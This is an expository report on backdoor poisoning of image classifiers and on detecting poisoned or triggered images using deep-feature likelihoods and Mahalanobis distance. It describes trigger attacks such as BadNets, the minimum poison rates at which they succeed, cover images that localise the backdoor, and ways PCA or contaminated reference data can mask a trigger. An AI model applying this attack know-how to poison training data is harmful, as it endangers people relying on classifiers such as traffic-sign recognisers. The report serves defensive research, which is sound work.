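# Detecting backdoor poisoning in image classifiers with uncertainty estimates and deep-feature likelihoods

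## How a trigger in training images creates a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the result to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled pictures through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Because the weights depend on the training images, a person who can alter some of those images has some control over the network.

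A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning, or tampering with training data, in which the damage is meant to stay hidden until the attacker can use it. The attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and usually gives these poisoned images a false label. During training, the network learns a rule, the backdoor, that produces the attacker's label when the trigger is present. On images without the trigger, the network works about as well as it would have without the poisoning.

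Getting poisoned images into a training set can be easy. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An outsider can put corrupted images online and wait for a web scraper to collect them.

### The BadNets attack

Later studies still use the attack from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as their standard case. Gu and colleagues first tested it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and added a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies false labels, added them to the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture. They had checked that this corner is dark in every original image,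 so no unaltered image contains the trigger.

In one series of runs, they tried to make the network label each digit as each other digit, 90 pairs in all. They then tested it on triggered images, which carry the trigger and reach the network only after training. It failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of these images. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower.

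The attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

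*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines two quantities that describe such an attack. The poison rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of training images. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier gives the attacker's label. If the attacker wants all triggered images assigned to a single target class, the test excludes images that already belong to that class.

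For some digit pairs, Gu and colleagues had to change the learning settings before training would converge. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker can do, allowed this because the attacker is an outside firm that a user hires to train the network. Guo and colleagues call this full control. Under partial control, the attacker can only add images to the data, and someone else does the training. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a partial-control attacker who controls some of the data sources but does not interfere with the training process. This attacker may still know the network's architecture, and may know which defence is in place.

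### One target class, or a shift for every class

The attacker also chooses the rule that links trigger and label. Under the simplest rule, every triggered image goes to one target class, whatever it shows. Gu and colleagues also tested a rule that labels each triggered digit as the next one, so a 3 is labelled 4. The network must then still recognise the 3 to output 4. On average, the backdoored network missed the attacker's label for only 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images. Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) used this next-class rule to test detectors in *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*.

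The relabelling rule affects how concentrated the poisoned images are in each class. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. Suppose an attacker alters and relabels 500 of them, a poison rate of 1%. If all 500 come from other classes and go to one target class, that class grows to 5,500 images, about 9% of them poisoned. Under the next-class rule, the 500 images are spread across all ten classes, and only about 1% of each class is poisoned. A method that looks for an odd group within a class then has a much smaller group to find.

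### Why the network learns the trigger

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, write the training loss on a poisoned dataset as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss on one image $x$ with label $y$, $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_b$ is the poisoned data. Training lowers the total loss over both datasets without distinguishing between them, so the network ends up fitting both.

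A linear classifier, for example, computes a score for each class by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the attacker has added one bright pixel to training images of various digits and labelled them all 0.

1. Early in training the classifier gets these images wrong. A poisoned 7 looks like a 7, and its label is 0.
2. The algorithm could reduce the loss by raising the score for 0 on anything shaped like a 7. The honest 7s in the training set push those weights back.
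3. The weight that links the trigger pixel to class 0 meets no such resistance. The pixel is dark in every clean image, and a weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the score.
4. Every poisoned image pushes that weight in the same direction, whatever digit lies underneath. The weight grows until the bright pixel outweighs the digit.

Step 3 also explains the good clean accuracy. The weight that carries the backdoor has no effect on an image whose corner is dark.

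Deep networks can learn internal features that respond to the trigger. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares random label changes with a trigger attack on three simple classifiers, trained on 8,000 images each from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Randomly changing 20% of the MNIST labels lowered the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a linear method, by about 7 points. Poisoning the same share of images with a 3×3 white square and a fixed false label lowered it by a quarter of a point, and the classifier assigned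 98.8% of triggered images to the target class. Random false labels contradict the clean data in a way the classifier cannot reconcile, but a trigger marks exactly which images have the false label, so the classifier can learn that label with little effect on clean images.

Networks also learn the backdoor quickly. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit the simplest predictive feature first, which *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) applies to triggers. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also reports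 faster learning in most cases, but in some BadNets runs the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small model of the process exactly. The clean data form two bell-shaped clusters, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts it by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction and flips its label. The classifier is linear except for one added unit that responds to the square of its input. Without poison, the weight on that unit is exactly zero. With poison, the weight becomes nonzero and the unit detects the trigger, while clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order $\pi^2$.

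The squared unit lets the attack succeed with a weaker trigger when poison is scarce. As the poison fraction $\pi$ shrinks, the required trigger strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a purely linear classifier, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for the classifier with the squared unit. An attacker who cuts the poison a hundredfold must therefore make the trigger ten times stronger in the linear case, but only about three times stronger with the squared unit. The calculation assumes that the squared unit is aligned with the trigger from the start, whereas a real network has to learn that direction. Still, when Seddik and Seddik trained full networks on three image sets, those that could adapt their internal features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction than those with frozen features. Khan and Abusaqer's linear classifiers are also consistent with the calculation, since a bright white square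 is a strong trigger.

### Why clean test accuracy reveals nothing

A held-out test set contains only ordinary images, which don't activate the backdoor, so adding more of them would not help detect it. A defender who knew the trigger could paste it onto a few images and check the classifier's predicted labels, but only the attacker knows the trigger.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in it. In one experiment, computer-generated hats pasted onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, worked as a trigger. The presence of a tennis ball could also steer a model that nobody had poisoned, which made it a natural trigger. Any detector therefore has to assume something about how poisoned images differ from rare but legitimate ones, and it fails when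 that assumption is wrong.

### How little poison is enough

Experiments often use a poison rate around 10%, which Gu and colleagues found sufficient on MNIST. Subedar and colleagues used rates from 10% to 50%. Attacks can succeed at much lower rates. Four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues ran at different rates on CIFAR-10 came close to 100% success at a poison rate of 0.5%. Guo and colleagues cite a face-recognition attack that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and exceeded 90% success at a rate of about 0.01%.

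In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each of several attacks still worked. A 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10 needed a rate of 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 training images. The model then assigned 99.9% of triggered images to the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 91.6%, the same as without poisoning. Fainter triggers needed more poisoned images. A slight change to a single pixel needed a rate of 0.5% to reach 91% success, and a patch blended into the picture at one-fifth strength needed 5% to reach 97%. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also names trigger size and the share of poisoned data among the factors that determine success, along with the complexity of the model.

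### How far the trigger overrides the picture

If the network has a separate response to the trigger, the trigger should also work on kinds of images the attacker never poisoned. Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They took 200 images from a single class, pasted a box-shaped trigger on them and labelled them as the target class. These images made up 0.5% of the training data. After training, they put the trigger on images from all classes and counted how many the network classified as the target. They also put it on random images that belonged to no class. Each figure below averages five repetitions.

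| Poisoned images | Classes they came from | Triggered images of all classes sent to target | Triggered images of the poisoned classes sent to target | Trigger-only images sent to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.5%) | 1 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 1,000 (2.5%) | 1 | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 (2.5%) | 5 | 83.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 2,000 (4.9%) | 1 | 67.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 (4.9%) | 10 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 100% |

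With the smallest dose, the trigger appeared on only one kind of sign during training, but it still redirected more than half of all signs to the target class. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network probably recognizes the trigger separately from the object and uses it as another basis for predicting the target class. The results on trigger-only images support this conclusion, because those images contain no sign that could have contributed to the prediction.

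The classifier follows the trigger in 98.7% of cases without a competing sign, but in only 54.6% when the picture shows a real sign from another class. An attacker can raise the lower figure, and using images from more classes does so more effectively than adding images from one class. Ten times as many images from the same class raised it only to 67.1%, while the same number from ten classes raised it to 95.8%.

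An attacker can also weaken the trigger's effect on other classes. Tang and colleagues did this by adding "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. When 2% of the training images were poisoned images from one class and 0.1% were cover images, the trigger redirected 97.0% of triggered images from that class to the attacker's chosen label, but only 12.1% of those from other classes.

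Newer measurements show that a backdoor's effect on uninvolved classes depends heavily on the kind of trigger. Yang and colleagues poisoned a single class of CIFAR-10 and recorded how often triggered images from uninvolved classes were classified as the target class. The rate was 54% for a small patch, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues had found on traffic signs. It was under 4% for a trigger that slightly warps the image and 2.5% for one that coarsens the colours. The patch attack of 2017 is therefore a good model of dominant triggers but not of triggers in general.

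### What a defender can check

Guo and colleagues sort defences by what they examine. In filtering, the defender searches the training set for poisoned images, deletes them and retrains. In screening, a detector inspects each incoming image at run time and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger. In model inspection, the defender tests whether a trained network contains a backdoor. Yang and colleagues propose a model-inspection detector that judges whether the network is backdoored and guesses the target class. This report leaves out model inspection and covers feature likelihoods and Bayesian uncertainty, which score individual images and so are used for filtering and screening.

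Only someone who holds the training data can filter it. A user who buys a finished network from an untrustworthy firm can still screen inputs or inspect the model. Missed images also matter more in filtering than in screening. Screening that misses one triggered image in ten can still do some good, but a filter with the same miss rate may achieve almost nothing. If it removes 450 of 500 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, the remaining 50 are about 0.1% of the training set, which was enough for Yang and colleagues' patch to create a backdoor.

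Both tasks commonly rely on deep features, the activations that an image produces at an intermediate layer of the network. These activations are a list of numbers that places the image at a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in the layer. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of this space. Any image whose features fall inside the region gets the target label, and the trigger shifts an image's features into it. Patterns that look nothing like the original trigger can cause a similar shift, which is a reason to search features as well as pixels.

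A detector also needs a standard for what is normal. Many detectors use a clean reference set, meaning images that the defender trusts to be free of poison. Subedar and colleagues used half of a clean held-out set as their reference set. Tang and colleagues, whose detector compares the spread of features across classes, tried reference sets 1% to 10% the size of the training data.

### How to score a detector

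A detector of this kind gives every image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned (or triggered) images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers compare detectors across all thresholds by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. A value well below 50% is also informative, because it means the detector tends to give clean images the higher scores. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes that reversing the predictions then gives a better result. This matters when researchers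 disagree on whether a trigger raises or lowers uncertainty.

The other common summary is the AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against the true positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. It depends on how many clean images could be flagged by mistake, so the AUPR has no fixed chance level.

A detector that assigns scores at random, with a threshold that flags half of all images, will on average flag 5 of 10 poisoned images and 5 of 10 clean ones, for a precision of 50%. If the test has 90 clean images instead of 10, the detector still flags half of each group, but that is now 5 poisoned and 45 clean images, so precision drops to 10%. A stricter threshold that flags a fifth of the images catches 2 poisoned and 18 clean ones, which leaves precision at 10%. Within each test, precision is the same at every threshold, so the AUPR of random guessing is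 50% in the balanced test and 10% in the other, while the AUROC is 50% in both.

The chance level of the AUPR is therefore the base rate, which is the share of test images in the positive class. The base rate can differ from the poison rate. For example, if an experimenter poisons 10% of the training set but tests the detector on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, chance is 50%.

The class mix also affects the results of good detectors. One that flags 80% of poisoned and 10% of clean images has a precision of 89% in the balanced test (8 of 9 flagged images) and 47% in the unbalanced one (8 of 17). *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) states that precision changes with the class mix, while the true positive rate does not. Some researchers prefer the AUPR for rare events for this reason, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024)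 finds no grounds for treating it as the better measure in every such case. The AUPR is also easier to misread, because random guessing scores 90% if the experimenter counts clean images as the positive class in the test with 90 clean and 10 poisoned images.

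## The case for feature likelihood: triggered images look unlike clean ones inside the network

A classifier assigns the label with the highest score, so very different activations can produce the same label. Suppose a backdoored network labels a cat with a yellow square in the corner as a dog. A real dog gets that label because many neurons respond to parts of a dog, but the cat gets it because some neurons respond to the square, and many others may still respond to the cat. A defender can therefore measure how typical the image's deep features are of real dogs. This measure, the feature likelihood, is the probability density of the features under a distribution fitted to reference images, and it should be low for the triggered cat.

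The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for feature likelihood. Most classifiers compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns the class scores into percentages that add up to 100. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* that these percentages only compare the classes with each other. An image that resembles nothing in the training set can still get 99% for "dog" if every other class scores much lower. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) add in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that confidence can be high for abnormal images that lie far from the boundary between classes. The likelihood drops as an image's features move away from those of real dogs, even if they also move further from the boundary.

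In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) ran the same CIFAR-10 images, with and without the BadNets trigger, through a backdoored network and a clean one. The trigger clearly shifted the activations of a neuron in the backdoored network's penultimate layer, but made almost no difference in the clean network. They also found that the trigger shifts the activations of different images in a similar direction. When they reversed the shift, the network gave most triggered images their original labels again, so information about the original object had survived.

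This experiment compares triggered cats with ordinary cats, but the detector has to tell triggered cats from dogs. The features of triggered cats could shift away from those of ordinary cats and end up among those of dogs. The argument therefore depends on triggered images being separable from clean members of the target class in a poisoned network's feature space, an observation that Li, Xiang and colleagues credit to Tran and colleagues (2018).

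### The method step by step

Ahuja and colleagues developed their method to detect out-of-distribution and adversarial images. Out-of-distribution images are unlike the training data. House numbers, for example, are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Adversarial images contain small changes that an attacker calculated to fool an ordinary network. Subedar and colleagues, from the same group at Intel, then applied the method to backdoors and got better results on digits than on photographs.

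The method leaves the trained network unchanged and works as follows:

1. **Choose layers.** Ahuja and colleagues used the last three layers of a small digit network and the last three blocks of two larger networks. They modelled each layer separately.
2. **Average-pool the activations.** Pooling replaces groups of neighbouring activations with their mean. Ahuja and colleagues pooled very large layers by a factor of 4, which they chose by trial, mainly to save computation.
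3. **Apply principal component analysis (PCA).** PCA finds perpendicular directions in feature space and orders them by how much the features vary along them. The method keeps enough of the leading directions to retain 99.5% of the total variance. This sometimes removed 90% of the dimensions.
4. **Fit a density to each class.** Ahuja and colleagues fitted the densities to training images. Subedar and colleagues used their clean reference set, which they call an "anchor point" for telling clean images from poisoned ones.
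5. **Score new images.** A new image goes through the same pooling and projection, and the detector computes the log-likelihood of the result. A low value marks the image as suspicious.

The simplest density is a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If $z$ is the list of $n$ reduced features, the log-likelihood under class $k$ is

$$\log p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,n\log 2\pi + \log\det\Sigma_k + (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right].$$

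Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the class. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With $M_k$ reference images in the class, the estimates are

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_i (z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top .$$

The last term in the log-likelihood is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. For uncorrelated features, it divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and sums the results. A deviation of 1 counts for little in a feature that normally varies by 10, but for a lot in one that normally varies by 0.1. The determinant term, $\log\det\Sigma_k$, grows with the overall spread of the class and lowers the density of widely spread classes, because their probability covers a larger volume.

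Step 5 does not specify which class to compare the image with. Lee and colleagues use the closest class, which could hide a backdoor attack. If the features of the triggered cat are still close to those of ordinary cats, the image will be scored as a typical cat and pass. Comparing it with the class that the network predicted, "dog", would flag it.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that the closest-class score is not proportional to the overall density of the data, even when every class is exactly Gaussian. They propose a score that sums the densities of all classes, which is correct under that assumption. The two scores performed almost identically on a CIFAR-10 network, where the new score had an average AUROC of 93.23% over six sets of unfamiliar images and the closest-class score had 93.24%.

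### Shared covariance, separate covariances and mixtures

Lee and colleagues gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix for all of them, estimated from the deviations of all training images from their class means. The first two terms of the log-likelihood are then constant, so it varies only with the Mahalanobis distance.

Their reason for sharing the matrix comes from the form of the softmax classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features is the density of that class times its frequency $\beta_c$, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. Multiplying out the Mahalanobis term gives

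$$z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

With a shared matrix, the first part is the same for every class and cancels out of the fraction. The result is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top z + b_{c'})}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c ,$$

which is exactly a softmax classifier with weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$. Lee and colleagues therefore suggested that the features of a trained softmax network might follow Gaussians with a shared covariance. In support, they found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own softmax output.

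However, a network can have a softmax output without Gaussian features, even though Gaussians that share a covariance matrix lead to a softmax classifier. Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and plotted its two output scores. The two digits formed clouds of clearly different shapes, which a shared matrix cannot describe. They also note that the derivation covers only the layer that feeds the softmax, so it doesn't justify sharing a matrix in the inner layers.

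One alternative is to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. The likelihood then depends on the determinant of each class's matrix as well as the Mahalanobis distance. Another is a Gaussian mixture, which describes each class as a weighted sum of several Gaussians. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate its advantage with points along the edge of an ellipse. A single Gaussian peaks in the empty middle, while a mixture of ten can follow the edge. They fitted mixtures with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between assigning points to the component Gaussians and re-estimating them. They chose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters.

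More flexible densities need more data because they have more parameters to estimate. A covariance matrix for 100 features contains 5,050 distinct numbers. Separate matrices for ten classes contain 50,500, and a mixture of five Gaussians for each class, each with its own matrix, raises the total to 252,500.

### Too few images for the covariance

The Gaussian formula cannot be evaluated when there are fewer images than features. Two points in a plane always lie on a line, so a sample of two shows no variation perpendicular to that line. More generally, $M$ images can vary in at most $M-1$ independent directions around their mean. If a defender has 300 clean images per class and 512 features, the images of each class do not vary in at least 213 directions. The covariance matrix is then singular, so it has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by a variance of zero.

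A shared covariance matrix eases the problem. Ten classes of 300 images provide 3,000 images for one matrix, which is enough in principle for 512 features. But *Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix in Lee and colleagues' method is often singular, in which case a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to directions in which the reference images don't vary, so if a trigger shifts the features along one of them, the shift adds nothing to the distance even though it is extremely unusual.

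Directions with very small variance can also make the score unreliable. The formula divides by the variance, which the defender estimates from limited data, so when the variance is tiny, small errors in the estimate can greatly change the score. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports that, in a robotics setting, the Mahalanobis distance detected every abnormal case but was prone to overfitting the calibration images, and that unstable inversion of the covariance matrix can make it reject valid cases that merely look different.

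Ahuja and colleagues use pooling and PCA to avoid these problems. PCA discards the directions with the smallest variance, and with fewer dimensions, a defender needs fewer images per class. They argue that the reduction improves detection because it makes separate covariances and mixtures usable.

### What PCA can throw away

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a trigger may shift features in a direction along which clean images hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01 among clean images of the target class (standard deviations of 2 and 0.1), and a trigger shifts the second feature by 0.5 but leaves the first unchanged.

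The shift adds $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The average squared distance of clean images is only 2, one for each feature, so the trigger would stand out. The same shift in the first feature would add only $0.5^2/4 \approx 0.06$. But the first feature holds $4/4.01$, or about 99.75%, of the total variance. A rule that keeps 99.5% of the variance would therefore drop the second feature, and the detector would give the triggered image and the clean one the same score.

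Fitting the density to poisoned data weakens the same signal. Suppose 9% of the target class carries the trigger, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. The mean of the second feature moves 0.045 towards the triggered images, and its variance triples to about 0.03. A triggered image now adds about 7 to the squared distance instead of 25, even without PCA. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes the same effect in ordinary data, where outliers stretch the covariance and make unfamiliar images appear closer.

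Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that low-variance directions do most of the work in real networks. They wrote the squared distance as a sum over principal components,

$$\Delta^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the image's deviation along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of that component. They could then compute the distance from any subset of components. Their network had 512 final features and knew the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers. The nine components with the most variance alone reached an AUROC of 88.09%. The other 503 reached 94.05%, slightly more than the 93.92% for all 512.

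In a separate test, a simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with the first nine components and 20.5% accurate with the rest. The directions that best revealed unfamiliar images were therefore nearly useless for telling the classes apart. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains why variance becomes so concentrated. The means of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ directions, which is nine for CIFAR-10. If training makes the images within each class nearly identical in feature space, almost all the remaining variance lies in those directions.

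Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted a single Gaussian to all the features, ignoring the classes. Its AUROC was also 93.92%. The success of the Mahalanobis distance on house numbers therefore does not show that it relied on a mismatch with a particular class. Ignoring the classes lowered the AUROC more in some tests with adversarial images, from 85.3% to 73.5% for one attack on a network with 100 classes. Adversarial images resemble triggered ones in that an attacker has made the network misclassify a recognizable object.

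A year after its first paper, the Intel group warned in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) that an abnormal image can land close to the clean ones after PCA projection and get a high likelihood. The reduction can be large. In the last layer they examined of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the training images varied in only 85 of 512 dimensions, and 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance.

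Their remedy is a second score, the reconstruction error. The detector maps the reduced features back into the original space and measures their distance from the original features. In the made-up example, the error would be about 0.5 for the triggered image and typically about 0.1 for clean images, so the second score would recover the signal that PCA removed.

On real data, neither score was always better. For that network and house numbers, the reconstruction error had an AUROC of 96.7% in the last layer examined, against 95.0% for the likelihood. One layer further in, the reconstruction error's AUROC dropped to 48.5%, about chance, while the likelihood's was 88.8%. Ndiour and colleagues raised the reconstruction error's AUROC in that inner layer to 92.4% by using kernel PCA, which can follow curved structures.

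Discarding directions did little harm in the last layer, where the Mahalanobis distance without PCA scored 95.2%. House numbers probably differ from animals and vehicles in many directions, so the projection keeps enough of them to tell the images apart. A small trigger might affect far fewer directions. Ndiour and colleagues chose how much variance to keep by testing on a separate set of unfamiliar photographs, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot be sure that a setting chosen this way will work for it.

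### The 2019 results on unfamiliar and adversarial images

The evidence that made separate covariances attractive comes from 2019 experiments on small images. Ahuja and colleagues ran nine tests with three networks, one trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. Each test required the detector to separate ordinary test images from either images in an unfamiliar data set or adversarial images. The table gives the average AUROC gain over a shared covariance, in percentage points, and the median gain for separate covariances, calculated from their individual results.

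| Layer | Mean gain, separate covariances | Median gain, separate covariances | Mean gain, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| One further in | 6.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Two further in | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

The gains increase with distance from the output. Ahuja and colleagues expected this, since the softmax argument for a shared matrix applies only to the last layer. Separate covariances helped mainly where the shared matrix had failed. Two such tests account for most of the average gain of 9 points. The AUROC rose from 62.6% to 92.0% on adversarial digits, and from 51.1% to 78.1% on house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network. The average gain on the other seven tests was about 3.5 points, and one of those results got slightly worse.

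Mixtures are more flexible, but they brought no consistent further benefit. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the larger number of parameters made the estimates less reliable. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, mixtures reached about 75% in a network's inner layers, compared with 82.9% for separate covariances and 84.3% for the shared matrix.

In the test that most resembled a backdoor trigger, Ahuja and colleagues used a video attack that adds a border four pixels wide to each frame and leaves the rest of most frames intact. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could reduce its accuracy at recognizing human activities from 84.1% to 4.2%. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 12% as a detector, because the network was usually more confident about the attacked clips than about the genuine ones. The likelihood of last-layer features had an AUROC of 83.2% with a shared covariance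 and 99.4% with separate covariances.

A confident wrong label can therefore come with very unusual features, as the argument about triggers requires. But the border differs from a trigger in an important way, because the network had never seen the border during training, whereas a backdoored network has learned to treat the trigger as a sign of the target class.

### Which layer to examine

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of density. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' tests, the density with separate covariances had an AUROC of 69.9% in the last block, 95.2% in the block before it and 78.2% in the one before that. In the best block, all three kinds of density had AUROCs within a percentage point of each other.

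Lee and colleagues combined the layers' scores in a weighted sum. In a test with images of house numbers and a CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC from 93.92% to 98.37%. Slightly changing each image before scoring, to bring it closer to its nearest class, raised the AUROC to 99.14%. They learned the layer weights from validation examples that included abnormal images. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no triggered images for learning these weights, although Lee and colleagues found that settings tuned on a simple adversarial attack also worked for more complex ones.

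Layer weights tuned to detect one pattern can fail on another. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a network on chest X-rays and pasted grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image at random positions. The Mahalanobis distance detected the squares best in the earlier layers and poorly in the last hidden layer, which many researchers use by default. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and the layer weights that worked best for one shape worsened detection of the other.

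Real objects gave a similar result. When the unfamiliar feature was a pacemaker, the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 57.1% and the best layer 75.1%. An equal-weight sum of all layers reached 64.5%, or 71.4% without the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using separate detectors at several depths and treating an image as abnormal if any detector flags it. They showed that this can work better than one weighted sum, but they set the thresholds using the abnormal images. *TrustMix* (2026) more simply averages the distances from several intermediate blocks, which also gave a better signal than the last layer alone.

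The grey squares are hard to detect in the last hidden layer, but this may not be true of trigger patches, even though they look similar. A square doesn't help an ordinary network classify an image, so its effect can fade before the output. In a backdoored network, the trigger determines the label, so it must have some effect on the last hidden layer.

### Corrections since 2019

Later work has changed the advice on which density to use. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 networks trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It measured the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, this miss rate averaged 42.5% but varied widely between networks with similar classification accuracy.

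They traced much of the variation to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with many dimensions, the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations largely average out. For a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it should therefore stay close to

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the feature variances. In networks where the detector worked badly, the lengths varied much more than this, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors looked familiar to the detector, whatever they showed. Even plain black images could pass, because they produce weak activations.

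Müller and Hein correct for this by dividing each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the shared covariance. The average miss rate fell to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 networks improved. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produces well-behaved lengths. For one network tested on a carefully cleaned set of unfamiliar photographs, the miss rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The correction also helped on the smaller data sets common in backdoor research, lowering the average miss rate from 69% to 46% for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

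Gaussian mixtures did much worse on ImageNet, with an average miss rate of 56.3% even after normalization, so the gains Ahuja and colleagues found on small data sets do not justify preferring more flexible densities in general. ImageNet has roughly a thousand training images per class, and one of the networks Müller and Hein examined closely has 1,024 features, which leaves little data for estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class. Newer work still starts from a shared covariance, including *MahaVar* (2026), which measures how much an image's distances to the different class means vary.

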